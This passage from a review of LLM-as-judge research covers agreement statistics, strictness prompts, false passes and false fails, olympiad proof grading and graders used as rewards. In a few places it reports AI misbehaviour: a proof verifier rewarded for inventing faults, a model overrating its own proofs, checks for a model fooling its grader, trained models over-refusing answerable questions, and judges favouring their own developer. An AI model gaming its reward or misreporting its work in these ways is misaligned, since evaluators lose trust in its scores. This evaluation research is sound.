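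| Question | Advice and decisions: raw agreement | Alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Was the response helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Was the response safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |

Raw agreement on helpfulness was almost the same for both kinds of request, but alpha was four times as high for violence and crime, probably because the judges called nearly all the advice helpful and so would have agreed on most of it by chance. Refusals of the advice requests were even rarer. The figures imply that only about 0.2% of the verdicts on refusal were "yes", so a handful of verdicts determined the alpha of 0.40.

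Skewed labels only partly explain the safety result. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, arguing that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges were much more permissive. Six judges make 15 pairs, and 10 of those don't include Haiku. If the other five always agreed with each other, raw agreement would be 67% even if Haiku contradicted them on every response. Agreement of 73.8% is therefore possible even when one judge applies a completely different standard. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whose standard was better.

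However, a low kappa doesn't always mean the judge is bad. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, compares Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts with human labels. Kappa was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but about zero for two very rare types. With so few real violations, a couple of disagreements can bring kappa close to zero, and there is little evidence about whether the judge can spot them.

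For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its skewed data and reports raw agreement alongside two measures less sensitive to skew. When the correct verdicts are known, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) instead recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on the two classes. A judge that calls everything safe then scores only 50%, however rare the unsafe answers are.

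A strictness instruction can itself skew the scores. The two models that gave essentially every student zero in Habibullah and colleagues' exam study must have had almost perfect raw agreement with each other, but a teacher would learn nothing about the students from that agreement.

### Agreement among judges

LLM judges can agree with one another because they make the same mistakes, so evaluators can be misled when they treat agreement between judges as a sign that the judges are right, as they sometimes do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges and Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, on seven sets of work that people had rated on ordered levels. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, weighted kappa was 0.38 between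 judges and 0.18 between judges and people. For replies by AI assistants, it was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

The judges' shared severity could explain some of this, because all four gave lower scores than the people did on six of the seven sets. Unreliable human labels could also explain some of it. Six of the sets had several human raters, and on four of those six, the judges agreed with the human labels slightly better than a typical rater agreed with the other raters. But the judges also shared specific errors. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

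When judges share errors like these, a panel of them is less informative than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, ten judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

How closely judges agree with people also depends on the task. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested 42 judges on material in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

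Averaging scores can also raise agreement. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the typical correlation was 0.83 between two judges and 0.65 between a judge and a person. The correlation between the average of three judges and the average of three people was 0.78, higher than the 0.71 between individual people.

LLM judges don't always agree well with one another. In the study by Li and colleagues, the average score from 12 people had a reliability (ICC) of 0.93 on news summaries, while the average from six language models had only 0.57. The difference in panel size explains little of this gap, since six people would still reach about 0.87. Differences in severity may explain more, because they lower this kind of ICC but not correlation, so a panel's scores can correlate well and still have a low ICC.

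No published study appears to have tested directly whether strict wording makes judges agree more with one another, though several ran related tests. Song and colleagues gave six models the same work with neutral and strict prompts, but compared each model only with the human graders. Laddha and colleagues tried strict and lenient roles on several small models and reported the models' accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. They found that all 60 combinations gave the same verdict on 429 of 600 answers, but didn't report whether the models agreed more under one prompt than another.

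Some indirect evidence suggests that strict wording can push judges' scores apart. In Habibullah and colleagues' study, the four proprietary models' average marks ranged over 3.6 marks under the neutral prompt and 4.7 under the strict one. Song and colleagues' strict prompt also affected some models far more than others. An instruction to be harsh will make models' scores less alike if the models differ in how far they take it. A specific rule, such as a cap of 3 on any essay without evidence, might bring scores closer together because it gives every judge the same standard, provided they agree on what counts as evidence.

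A first test could use Song and colleagues' existing scores to compare agreement between each pair of models under the two prompts. A fuller test would also have each judge score the same work twice, because judges don't always give the same score again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time and matched other judges' verdicts 76% of the time. If strict wording removed every systematic difference between those judges but didn't change their random variation, agreement between them would rise by only about 10 percentage points.

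## Strictness in right-or-wrong verdicts

If a strictness instruction only makes an accept-or-reject judge more likely to reject, the judge will accept fewer wrong answers (false passes) but reject more right ones (false fails). Its accuracy can stay the same even as its reported pass rate falls sharply.

### Equal accuracy, different pass rates

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A lenient judge accepts 98% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. A strict judge accepts 88% of the right answers and rejects 95% of the wrong ones.

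| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 58.8 | 52.8 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 32.0 | 38.0 |
| False passes | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| False fails | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Reported pass rate | 66.8% | 54.8% |

Both judges make 9.2 mistakes, so they are equally accurate, but their pass rates are 12 points apart. The true pass rate is 60%. Accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of mistake, while the error in the pass rate depends on the difference between them:

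$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (FP + FF), \qquad \text{reported pass rate} - \text{true pass rate} = FP - FF$$

Here $FP$ and $FF$ are false passes and false fails as shares of all the answers. The two judges also separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with a sensitivity ($d'$) of 2.9 for the lenient judge and 2.8 for the strict one. If one research group used the lenient judge and another used the strict one on the same model, they would publish very different results, and the judges' shared accuracy of 90.8% wouldn't explain the difference. An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the pass rate, but measuring those error rates requires labelled answers.

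The judges are equally accurate only because 60% of the answers are right. With other shares, one of them does better:

| Answers that are right | Lenient: accuracy | Lenient: pass rate | Strict: accuracy | Strict: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.6% | 35.6% | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| 60% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| 90% | 96.2% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 79.7% |

A strict judge suits a benchmark on which most answers are wrong, because there are many chances for a false pass and few for a false fail. But if the models improve to 90% accuracy, the same judge will score them about 10 points too low.

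Real judges differ in this way too. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Most accepted nearly everything, including failures, like the programming judges with agreeableness bias. A smaller group, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, caught more of the failures but also rejected more of the successes. The most common mistake in every family of judges was accepting an unfinished task. The paper suggests telling judges to verify completion explicitly, but leaves this for future work. Such an instruction might help more than a general request for strictness because it directs the judge to the flaw it usually misses.

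### What a longer prompt did to the mistakes

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured how prompt wording affects the two kinds of mistake. They took 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them. Ten judge models graded every answer with each of three prompts: a minimal base prompt, a short prompt with four examples, and a long prompt with 14 examples, a list of rules and a step-by-step procedure. Each judge used each prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 designs and 12,000 verdicts per prompt.

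The prompt hardly affected average accuracy, which was 96.5%, but it did affect the kind of mistake made. The counts below are calculated from the number of errors and the share that were false passes.

| Prompt | Accuracy | False passes | False fails | False passes as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

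The drop in false passes from 81.3% to 52.4% of errors greatly overstates how much better the long prompt was at catching wrong answers. The number of false passes fell by only a quarter, while false fails tripled. If false fails had stayed at 76, false passes would still have made up 77% of the errors.

Even so, the long prompt gave the more accurate pass rate. The base prompt produced 254 more false passes than false fails, which made the reported pass rate about 2.1 points too high. With the long prompt, the difference was 23, and the pass rate was 0.2 points too high. The long prompt got more individual verdicts wrong, but its false passes and false fails nearly cancelled out. It is therefore good enough for reporting a model's overall score, but not for deciding which answers to keep.

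The ten judges responded to the long prompt in very different ways, which the totals hide. Grouping them by what happened to their mistakes gives this:

| Judges | False passes, base → long | False fails, base → long |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 | 180 → 148 | 25 → 26 |
| GPT-5.5, gpt-oss 120b, Qwen 3.8 27B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 109 → 57 | 38 → 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra | 41 → 44 | 13 → 110 |

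The judges in the top row made fewer false passes and almost no extra false fails, so the long prompt seems to have improved them slightly. Those in the middle row made 52 fewer false passes and 52 more false fails, as if only their cut-points had moved. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra made about eight times as many false fails and caught no more wrong answers. The groups are based on these same results and the counts are small, so the exact figures don't mean much, but they show that the same prompt can improve one judge and harm another.

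The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Across all three prompts, false passes made up 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors and 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini may have favoured the answers because a related model wrote them. Reasoning effort made almost no difference, with false passes making up 69% of errors at the default level and 67% at the low one.

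This is only indirect evidence about strictness instructions, because the prompts differed in how detailed they were, not in how strict they told the judge to be. The long prompt includes some harsh rules, such as marking a whole answer incorrect if any part is wrong or missing, but it also has a lenient rule to accept equivalent forms of an answer. We can't tell which of the rules, steps or examples caused the change.

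The average design also made only about 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts, so changing four false passes to false fails would cut the share of its mistakes that were false passes by 19 points. And most of the labels came from the judges. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, as they did for 553 of the 600, their majority verdict became the label, so a mistake that nearly all of them shared would count as correct. The researchers labelled the other 47 answers by hand, and those 47 account for 79% of all the errors.

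### Strict and lenient roles

Laddha and colleagues tested explicitly strict and lenient wording. Two language models each answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. A program labeled the answers by checking them against the answer key, so the labels didn't depend on the judges. Small language models then judged the same answers, given the reference answer for each question. Five of these judges were tested in six roles, including critical reviewer and supportive teacher, and gave either a one-word verdict or a verdict after long reasoning.

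| Judge | Format | No role | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | One word | 89.55% | 89.80% | 89.33% |
| Phi-4 | Reasoning | 87.17% | 87.26% | 85.90% |
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 87.93% | 87.75% | 88.01% |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning | 87.81% | 87.71% | 87.79% |
| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% |
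| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning | 87.61% | 75.70% | 86.51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One word | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning | 83.70% | 78.34% | 81.26% |

Laddha and colleagues report that the accuracy of the top judges, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, varied by at most 0.55 points across the six roles when they gave one-word verdicts. With long reasoning, Phi-4's accuracy varied by 1.36 points.

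Stable accuracy doesn't prove that the roles had no effect on severity, as the example of the two equally accurate judges shows. Phi-4 made about 10 mistakes per 100 one-word verdicts without a role, and Laddha and colleagues say that 60% to 65% of the top judges' mistakes were false passes. If a strict role removed two false passes and added two false fails per 100 verdicts, the reported pass rate would fall by 4 points and accuracy would stay the same. The paper doesn't report false passes and false fails separately for each role. Qwen3-14B's accuracy, though, differed by no more than 0.08 points across all six roles. Mistakes are unlikely to have cancelled out that closely every time, so its verdicts probably changed very little.

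Weaker judges were less stable. In the strict role, Phi-4-mini lost 12 points of accuracy when it reasoned at length, and Laddha and colleagues found that its reasoning had started to cast doubt on correct answers. About 68% of the answers were correct, so if all the extra mistakes were correct answers marked wrong, the strict role made this judge reject roughly an additional one in six correct answers. In the lenient role, Llama 3.1 8B lost 10 points on one-word verdicts because it accepted wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning.

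Laddha and colleagues suggest that long reasoning might let a role influence the verdict more. The evidence is mixed. With reasoning, the range across roles was wider for three of the five judges but narrower for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of these effects may have nothing to do with strictness. With one-word verdicts, Qwen3-4B was more accurate with each of the six roles than with no role, and the lenient role helped it more than the strict one did. Phi-4-mini was less accurate with each of the six than with no role. Having any role at all seems to have affected these two judges, so a fair test of strict wording should compare it with a neutral role of similar length.

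### Why a reference answer leaves little room

A judge given a reference answer mostly has to decide whether another answer matches it. If the reference is "Canberra" and the answer is "Sydney", a harsh judge and a generous one will both reject it. In the threshold picture, right and wrong answers leave very different impressions, so few answers fall near the cut-point, where a strictness instruction could change the verdict.

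A judge's criterion ($c$) reflects how much evidence of a flaw it needs before it rejects an answer, so a lower $c$ means a stricter judge. Suppose an instruction lowers $c$ from 0 to −0.5. A judge with a sensitivity of 4, which would be plausible for easy matching, would then reject 6.7% of right answers instead of 2.3%. The typical judge of programming feedback had no reference answer and a sensitivity of about 1.1. If its criterion also moved from 0 to −0.5, it would reject 48% of right answers instead of 29%.

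Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results partly fit this explanation. Changing the prompt altered 2.5% of verdicts overall, but 17.5% on the 47 ambiguous answers. On those 47, the long prompt reduced total errors, as false passes fell from 297 to 229 while false fails rose from 62 to 87.

However, most of the extra false fails came from clearer cases. On the 124 answers where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, false fails rose from 14 to 139, while false passes fell only from 33 to 20. This is probably because the long prompt told judges to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to reject a response for a single critical error. A judge that rejected a response for a gap in its argument was following instructions, but if the final answer matched the reference, the verdict counts as a false fail here. A reference answer limits the effect of strictness only when judges grade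 solely on whether the response matches it. Laddha and colleagues' prompts told judges to ignore the reasoning, which may partly explain why strict wording had so little effect on their best judges.

### Partial matches and missing references

Partial matches are a problem even when there is an official answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%. It therefore reported a pass rate of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human raters. It sometimes rejected answers that people accepted because they were factually consistent but not specific enough. In contrast, GPT-4 Turbo accepted most incomplete answers when judging trivia. For answers like these, a rule about how much detail is enough would probably help more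 than telling the judge to be strict or lenient, because neither word defines what counts as complete.

In some tasks, the right answer depends on the rubric. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, the strict rubric told judges that an AI agent "must not" do certain things and counted any violation, while the lenient one used "should avoid" and counted only clear and significant violations. A verdict that changes from unsafe to safe between these rubrics may be correct both times. The paper calls an item clear if its human label is the same under a strict standard and a lenient one. Claude Haiku changed its verdict on 31.3% of the clear items, and each of those changes means it was wrong under one of the rubrics, unless the rubrics set very different standards from the ones the labellers used.

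Judges can also become stricter without any instruction to do so. In the same study, adding irrelevant details to the rubric, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The researchers suspect that the judges treated the official-looking additions as a sign of strictness.

When a judge isn't given the right answer to a question that has one, it has to make up for missing knowledge by being strict. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", using a judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a probability that each answer was correct. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained on its verdicts learned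 to answer every question instead of saying "I don't know".

To make the judge stricter, Yue and Vance raised the threshold until it accepted only 35% of answers. This did not change the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. One of the trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, initially answered roughly 80% of one question set correctly, so even a perfect judge with this limit would have had to reject more than half of the model's correct answers.

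The false fails were also concentrated in certain subjects. The judge rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct answers to training questions about capitals of former states. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the threshold was by then above 98%. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known. When Yue and Vance gave the same judge the reference answers and left its threshold at 0.5, the models it trained didn't refuse any questions about these capitals.

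A less extreme threshold didn't fully solve the problem. Yue and Vance also set the threshold so that the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, which made the overall pass rate correct. Llama still refused 42% of the former-state capitals it had known, compared with 4% to 5% when answers were rejected at random at the same overall rate. An evaluator who adjusts a judge's strictness until the total looks right should therefore also check the false fails for each kind of question. Adding more judges doesn't replace this check, because judges from four companies tended to reject the same right answers. Training with a majority vote of five judges at the 35% limit still made the models refuse most of the former-state capitals.

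## Strictness in grading proofs and chains of thought

A mathematical proof leaves a judge much more room for interpretation than a final answer does. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines, so the judge can't just check for a match with a reference proof. It has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before, and a strictness instruction could affect each of those decisions.

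### From a gap to a score

A judge of written reasoning has to find each gap, decide whether it matters and choose how many points to deduct. Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by $x$ without showing that $x$ isn't zero. The judge may miss this. If it notices, it has to work out whether the zero case is trivial or ruins the proof, and then whether to deduct one point or five out of seven. An instruction to look for unproved steps might help the judge find the gap, but a request to be harsh might only make it deduct more for gaps it would have found anyway.

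Experts can agree that something is missing from an answer and still disagree about how much it matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions from 0 to 10. All the graders gave similar scores on ten answers. The examiners disagreed about answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two gave these 6 to 8 points and the third gave 1 or 2, and the official grading rules don't settle who was right.

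None of the 26 models consistently agreed with the third examiner, and 22 scored in or near the majority's range. An instruction to be strict would presumably move their scores towards the third examiner's, but it would do so by changing the standard they apply, without making them read more accurately. The evaluator could set that standard more clearly by stating in the rubric how much to deduct for a missing citation.

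Precise rules may reduce such disputes. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges labelled proofs by language models as correct or incorrect, with guidelines for cases such as minor omissions and shortcuts. They could mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for less than 3% of the proofs. (A grader can be certain and still disagree with a colleague, of course.)

### How LLM grades compare with expert grades

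Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students with six proof problems worth seven points each. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts graded each solution. Three language models then graded the solutions too, with a marking scheme (a list of what earns and loses points), a correct solution and an example of a graded answer. These are some of the average totals out of 42:

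| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

The judges were very lenient, but their main problem was that they ranked the models poorly, which strictness would not have fixed. Across the eleven models, the Spearman correlation between a judge's totals and the experts' (calculated from the published averages) was about zero for o3-mini, 0.1 for Claude and 0.4 for o4-mini. If an instruction had lowered every score from o3-mini by 14 points, its average would have been about right, but it would still have ranked QwQ first, while the experts placed it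 near the bottom. The most accurate judge, o4-mini, also favoured models from its own developer, OpenAI, giving their answers 41.3% more points, based on how its grades differed from the experts'.

Those judges date from early 2025, and newer ones do better but still don't match experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the same six problems and added errors that should lower the score by a particular number of points, producing 48 flawed solutions. The weighted kappa between two expert graders was 0.76. Even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution, no model reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 with the experts. Without them, the highest was 0.53.

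Ospanov and colleagues also graded the solutions with four models under three published prompts, taking the most common of 16 grades each time. Severity depended heavily on the model. Under one of the prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 0.62 points too low on average, while Kimi K2.5 graded 2.15 points too high. Changing the prompt never moved a model's average by more than 0.44 points, though the prompts weren't designed to differ in strictness. The prompt that made DeepSeek harshest made the other three models slightly more generous than they were under the first prompt.

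A judge's average grade can also be nearly right when its individual grades are very unreliable. Ospanov and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B grade a set of flawed machine-written proofs without a marking scheme or any reasoning beforehand. Its grades were 3.40 points too low on average, and its kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was −0.11. After they trained it on graded examples, its grades were only 0.21 points too high on average, but its kappa was still 0.06.

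*RefGrader* (2025) reports that LLM judges can be lenient mainly toward weak work. Its judges had to find all the errors in a proof before grading it from 0 to 7. They still gave too many points to proofs that deserved between 0 and 4, but they graded better proofs more accurately. A judge like this needs to be harsher only on weak proofs, and a general instruction to be strict could easily lower the grades of strong ones too.

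Judges agree with experts much more closely when grades are averaged over many proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares an automatic grader with experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The correlation between the grader's and the experts' average grades for each model was 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. Errors on individual proofs partly cancel out in these averages, so the researchers recommend human checks wherever an individual grade has to be right.

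### A strict reading of the marking scheme

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) contains the most direct test of a strictness instruction on proofs. Experts graded 435 proofs, written by three language models for 145 competition problems, on a scale of 0 to 7. When two or more experts graded the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

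Three judges then graded the proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution. A flexible prompt told them to follow the marking scheme but give equal credit for other valid approaches. A strict prompt told them to apply the scheme literally and penalize any deviation, but it didn't tell them to keep top scores rare.

| Judge | Average error, flexible → strict | RMSE | Kendall's τ with experts |
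|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.01 → −0.30 | 1.27 → 1.42 | 0.502 → 0.457 |
| o4-mini | +0.76 → +0.40 | 1.82 → 1.72 | 0.476 → 0.443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.63 → +0.32 | 1.70 → 1.58 | 0.529 → 0.475 |

The strict prompt lowered every judge's average by about a third of a point. This reduced the error of the two lenient judges and increased the error of o3, which had not been lenient. All three judges became slightly worse at ranking the proofs. Ma and colleagues conclude that middling models benefit from stricter guidance because it reduces over-crediting. A simpler explanation fits the scores. The same downward shift reduces error for judges that score too high and increases it for those that don't.

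I wouldn't read much into the drop in rank agreement, because Kendall's τ compares proofs of the same problem and there were only three per problem. With a third prompt that gave hardly any guidance, o4-mini and Gemini ranked proofs about as badly as they did with the strict one. The flexible prompt may therefore have done well because it explicitly allowed other valid methods, which a literal reading of the marking scheme would penalize.

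Giving the judge more information had a larger effect than changing its instructions. Without a marking scheme or a correct solution, o3 graded 0.92 points too high on average. It overscored weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2) by 1.7 points but scored strong proofs (5 to 7) 0.8 points lower than it did with both documents. The documents thus lowered the grades of weak proofs and raised those of strong ones, which a change in severity alone can't do.

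Ma and colleagues also examined the errors of their best grader, which was o3 with the flexible prompt and five grades combined per proof. When a grade was seriously wrong, it was too high about as often as too low. The grader was too generous when a proof resembled the marking scheme but its central claim was false, or when it mistook a fatal error for a small omission. It was too harsh when it counted one flaw twice or required justification for every tiny step. Telling the grader to be strict might reduce the overly generous grades, but it seems likely to make the excessive demands for justification worse.

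### Real errors and invented faults

A judge can give a flawed proof the correct low score but justify it with a fault that doesn't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in training a model to verify proofs. Experts scored proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The verifier had to list a proof's problems and predict its score, but its reward depended only on the score and the format, so it could receive full reward for a flawed proof even if it invented the flaw.

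The researchers added a second check called meta-verification. Another model reads the proof and the verifier's criticism, then assesses whether the alleged faults exist and justify the score. When the researchers included this assessment in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate.

The true gain may be smaller, because those quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to score well with it. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier on experts' ratings of criticisms, which gives some protection against inflated ratings.

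They later used the second check to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier examines each proof many times.
2. Several meta-verification runs assess every criticism that reports a fault, and a majority of them must confirm it.
3. If enough of the criticisms with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
4. If no run finds a legitimate fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

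This process checks any error that even one examination reports, because the others may have missed it, and deducts points only if the error is confirmed. A single prompt that tells the judge to be strict usually has no such confirmation step.

In *pessimistic verification*, a language model checks a proof several times, and a single reported error is enough to reject it, with no confirmation step. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested several versions in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. The strictness comes from the rule for combining verdicts rather than from the prompt, which tells the judge to accept proofs with only minor, easily fixable problems. The rule resembles the minority veto that Jain and colleagues used on programming feedback, but it needs only one vote.

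If each check finds a real error in a flawed proof with probability $p$, and invents one in a correct proof with probability $q$, then $n$ independent checks reject these shares of the flawed and correct proofs:

$$1-(1-p)^n \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $p$ at 30% and $n$ at 7, the rule catches 92% of flawed proofs. If $q$ is 1%, it rejects only 7% of correct ones, but if $q$ is 5%, it rejects 30%. The method therefore depends on a judge that rarely invents faults. (Real checks are not independent, because a model tends to stumble over the same step each time.)

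The most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. On 300 proofs of olympiad problems, GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of correct proofs after a single check and rejected about 67.5% of flawed ones (calculated from the published summary score). With up to seven checks, it accepted 85.7% of correct proofs and rejected 84.2% of flawed ones. By the signal detection formulas, its sensitivity ($d'$) rose only from about 1.9 to 2.1, while its criterion ($c$) fell from 0.5 to nearly zero. Most of the change looks like the usual tradeoff of accepting fewer flawed proofs but rejecting more correct ones.

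Some of the false fails weren't false, however. Huang and colleagues read the complaints that led each judge to reject proofs with full marks from human graders, and sorted them by hand:

| Judge | Critical error that graders had missed | Minor error | Unfounded complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

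Half of the GPT-5-mini rejections in this sample were justified, so the benchmark understates how well the model did. But 18 of the 20 Qwen rejections were based on unfounded complaints, even though Qwen's summary score on the benchmark, which combines its accuracy on correct and flawed proofs, had risen from 0.52 to 0.79. Qwen caught many more flawed proofs than before, but nobody checked whether it rejected them for the right reasons.

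The samples are small, and the researchers who proposed the method did the sorting. They didn't sort the rejections made by single checks, so we can't tell whether the additional rejections were more or less justified than the original ones. Whether the nine minor errors in GPT-5's row justify rejection depends on the grading standard. A strict grader would reject those proofs, but the prompt told the judge to accept them.

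### When the judge can't check the fault

Criticism of code is easier to test than criticism of a written proof, because someone can run the code. A judge that only reads the code can't test its criticism this way. In Habibullah and colleagues' exam study, the models couldn't run the students' code, so the rule against partial credit for code that doesn't run led them to treat code they couldn't confirm was working as code that failed.

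A more elaborate prompt can also make a judge reject correct work, even if the prompt doesn't tell it to be harsh. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompt had this effect on academic questions. The same problem seems possible in code review, where a reviewer with a list of possible defects can object to a missing input check even if the specification guarantees valid input.

Huang and colleagues suggest using pessimistic verification to find bugs without running the code, though they tested it only on mathematics. A single unfounded complaint would be enough to reject a working program. An easy way to check a complaint would be to ask the reviewer for an input on which the program fails, then run the program on that input. This wouldn't work for some faults, such as code that is correct but hard to maintain.

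### Strict graders as training rewards

Developers also use proof graders to train models. If a grader accepts a bad argument during training, the model can learn to repeat it, whereas the same mistake on a benchmark produces one wrong score.

Shao and colleagues used their verifier to train a model that writes proofs. The rubric is demanding. A proof that relies on a published result without proving it can't get a 1, however sound the rest is. They also found that the model tended to call its own proofs correct when the verifier could easily find flaws, so they made it grade each proof it wrote. If the output has the right format, the reward is

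$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own score, and $m$ is the quality of its self-criticism. A correct proof with an accurate, well-argued self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the faults and nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect. The model can therefore gain by being strict with itself, but only when the strictness is accurate.

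The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Experts assessed these proofs, so a lenient verifier couldn't have inflated the scores. The results also relied on a very large search, in which a proof had to pass 64 checks to count as finished. Shao and colleagues didn't train a second model with a more lenient verifier, so it's unknown how much the strictness helped.

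In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. A language model graded its proofs from 0 to 7, using a separate marking scheme for each problem that included score caps and a list of claims that earn nothing. After the model had learned from another model's proofs, training with this grader raised its score from 33.3% to 44.9% on one set of proof problems, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on another. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not the training grader, graded these tests. An experienced human evaluator checked a sample and found no clear sign that the model had learned to fool Gemini, though Gemini's scores were occasionally a little too high.

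Qu and colleagues suggest tightening the penalties gradually during training. They haven't tested this, but it makes sense not to start with the tightest penalties, because their model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its attempts get the same score. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, all 16 fail about 3% of the time, but if a stricter grader cuts that chance to 5%, all 16 fail about 44% of the time. Partial credit would reduce this effect, though a strict grader may also give less of it.

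Strict rewards can do harm even when the model keeps learning. Training with Yue and Vance's strict judge led models to refuse questions they could answer, because the judge rejected correct answers in certain subjects. In proof writing, a model might similarly avoid a valid method because the grader always requires more detail.

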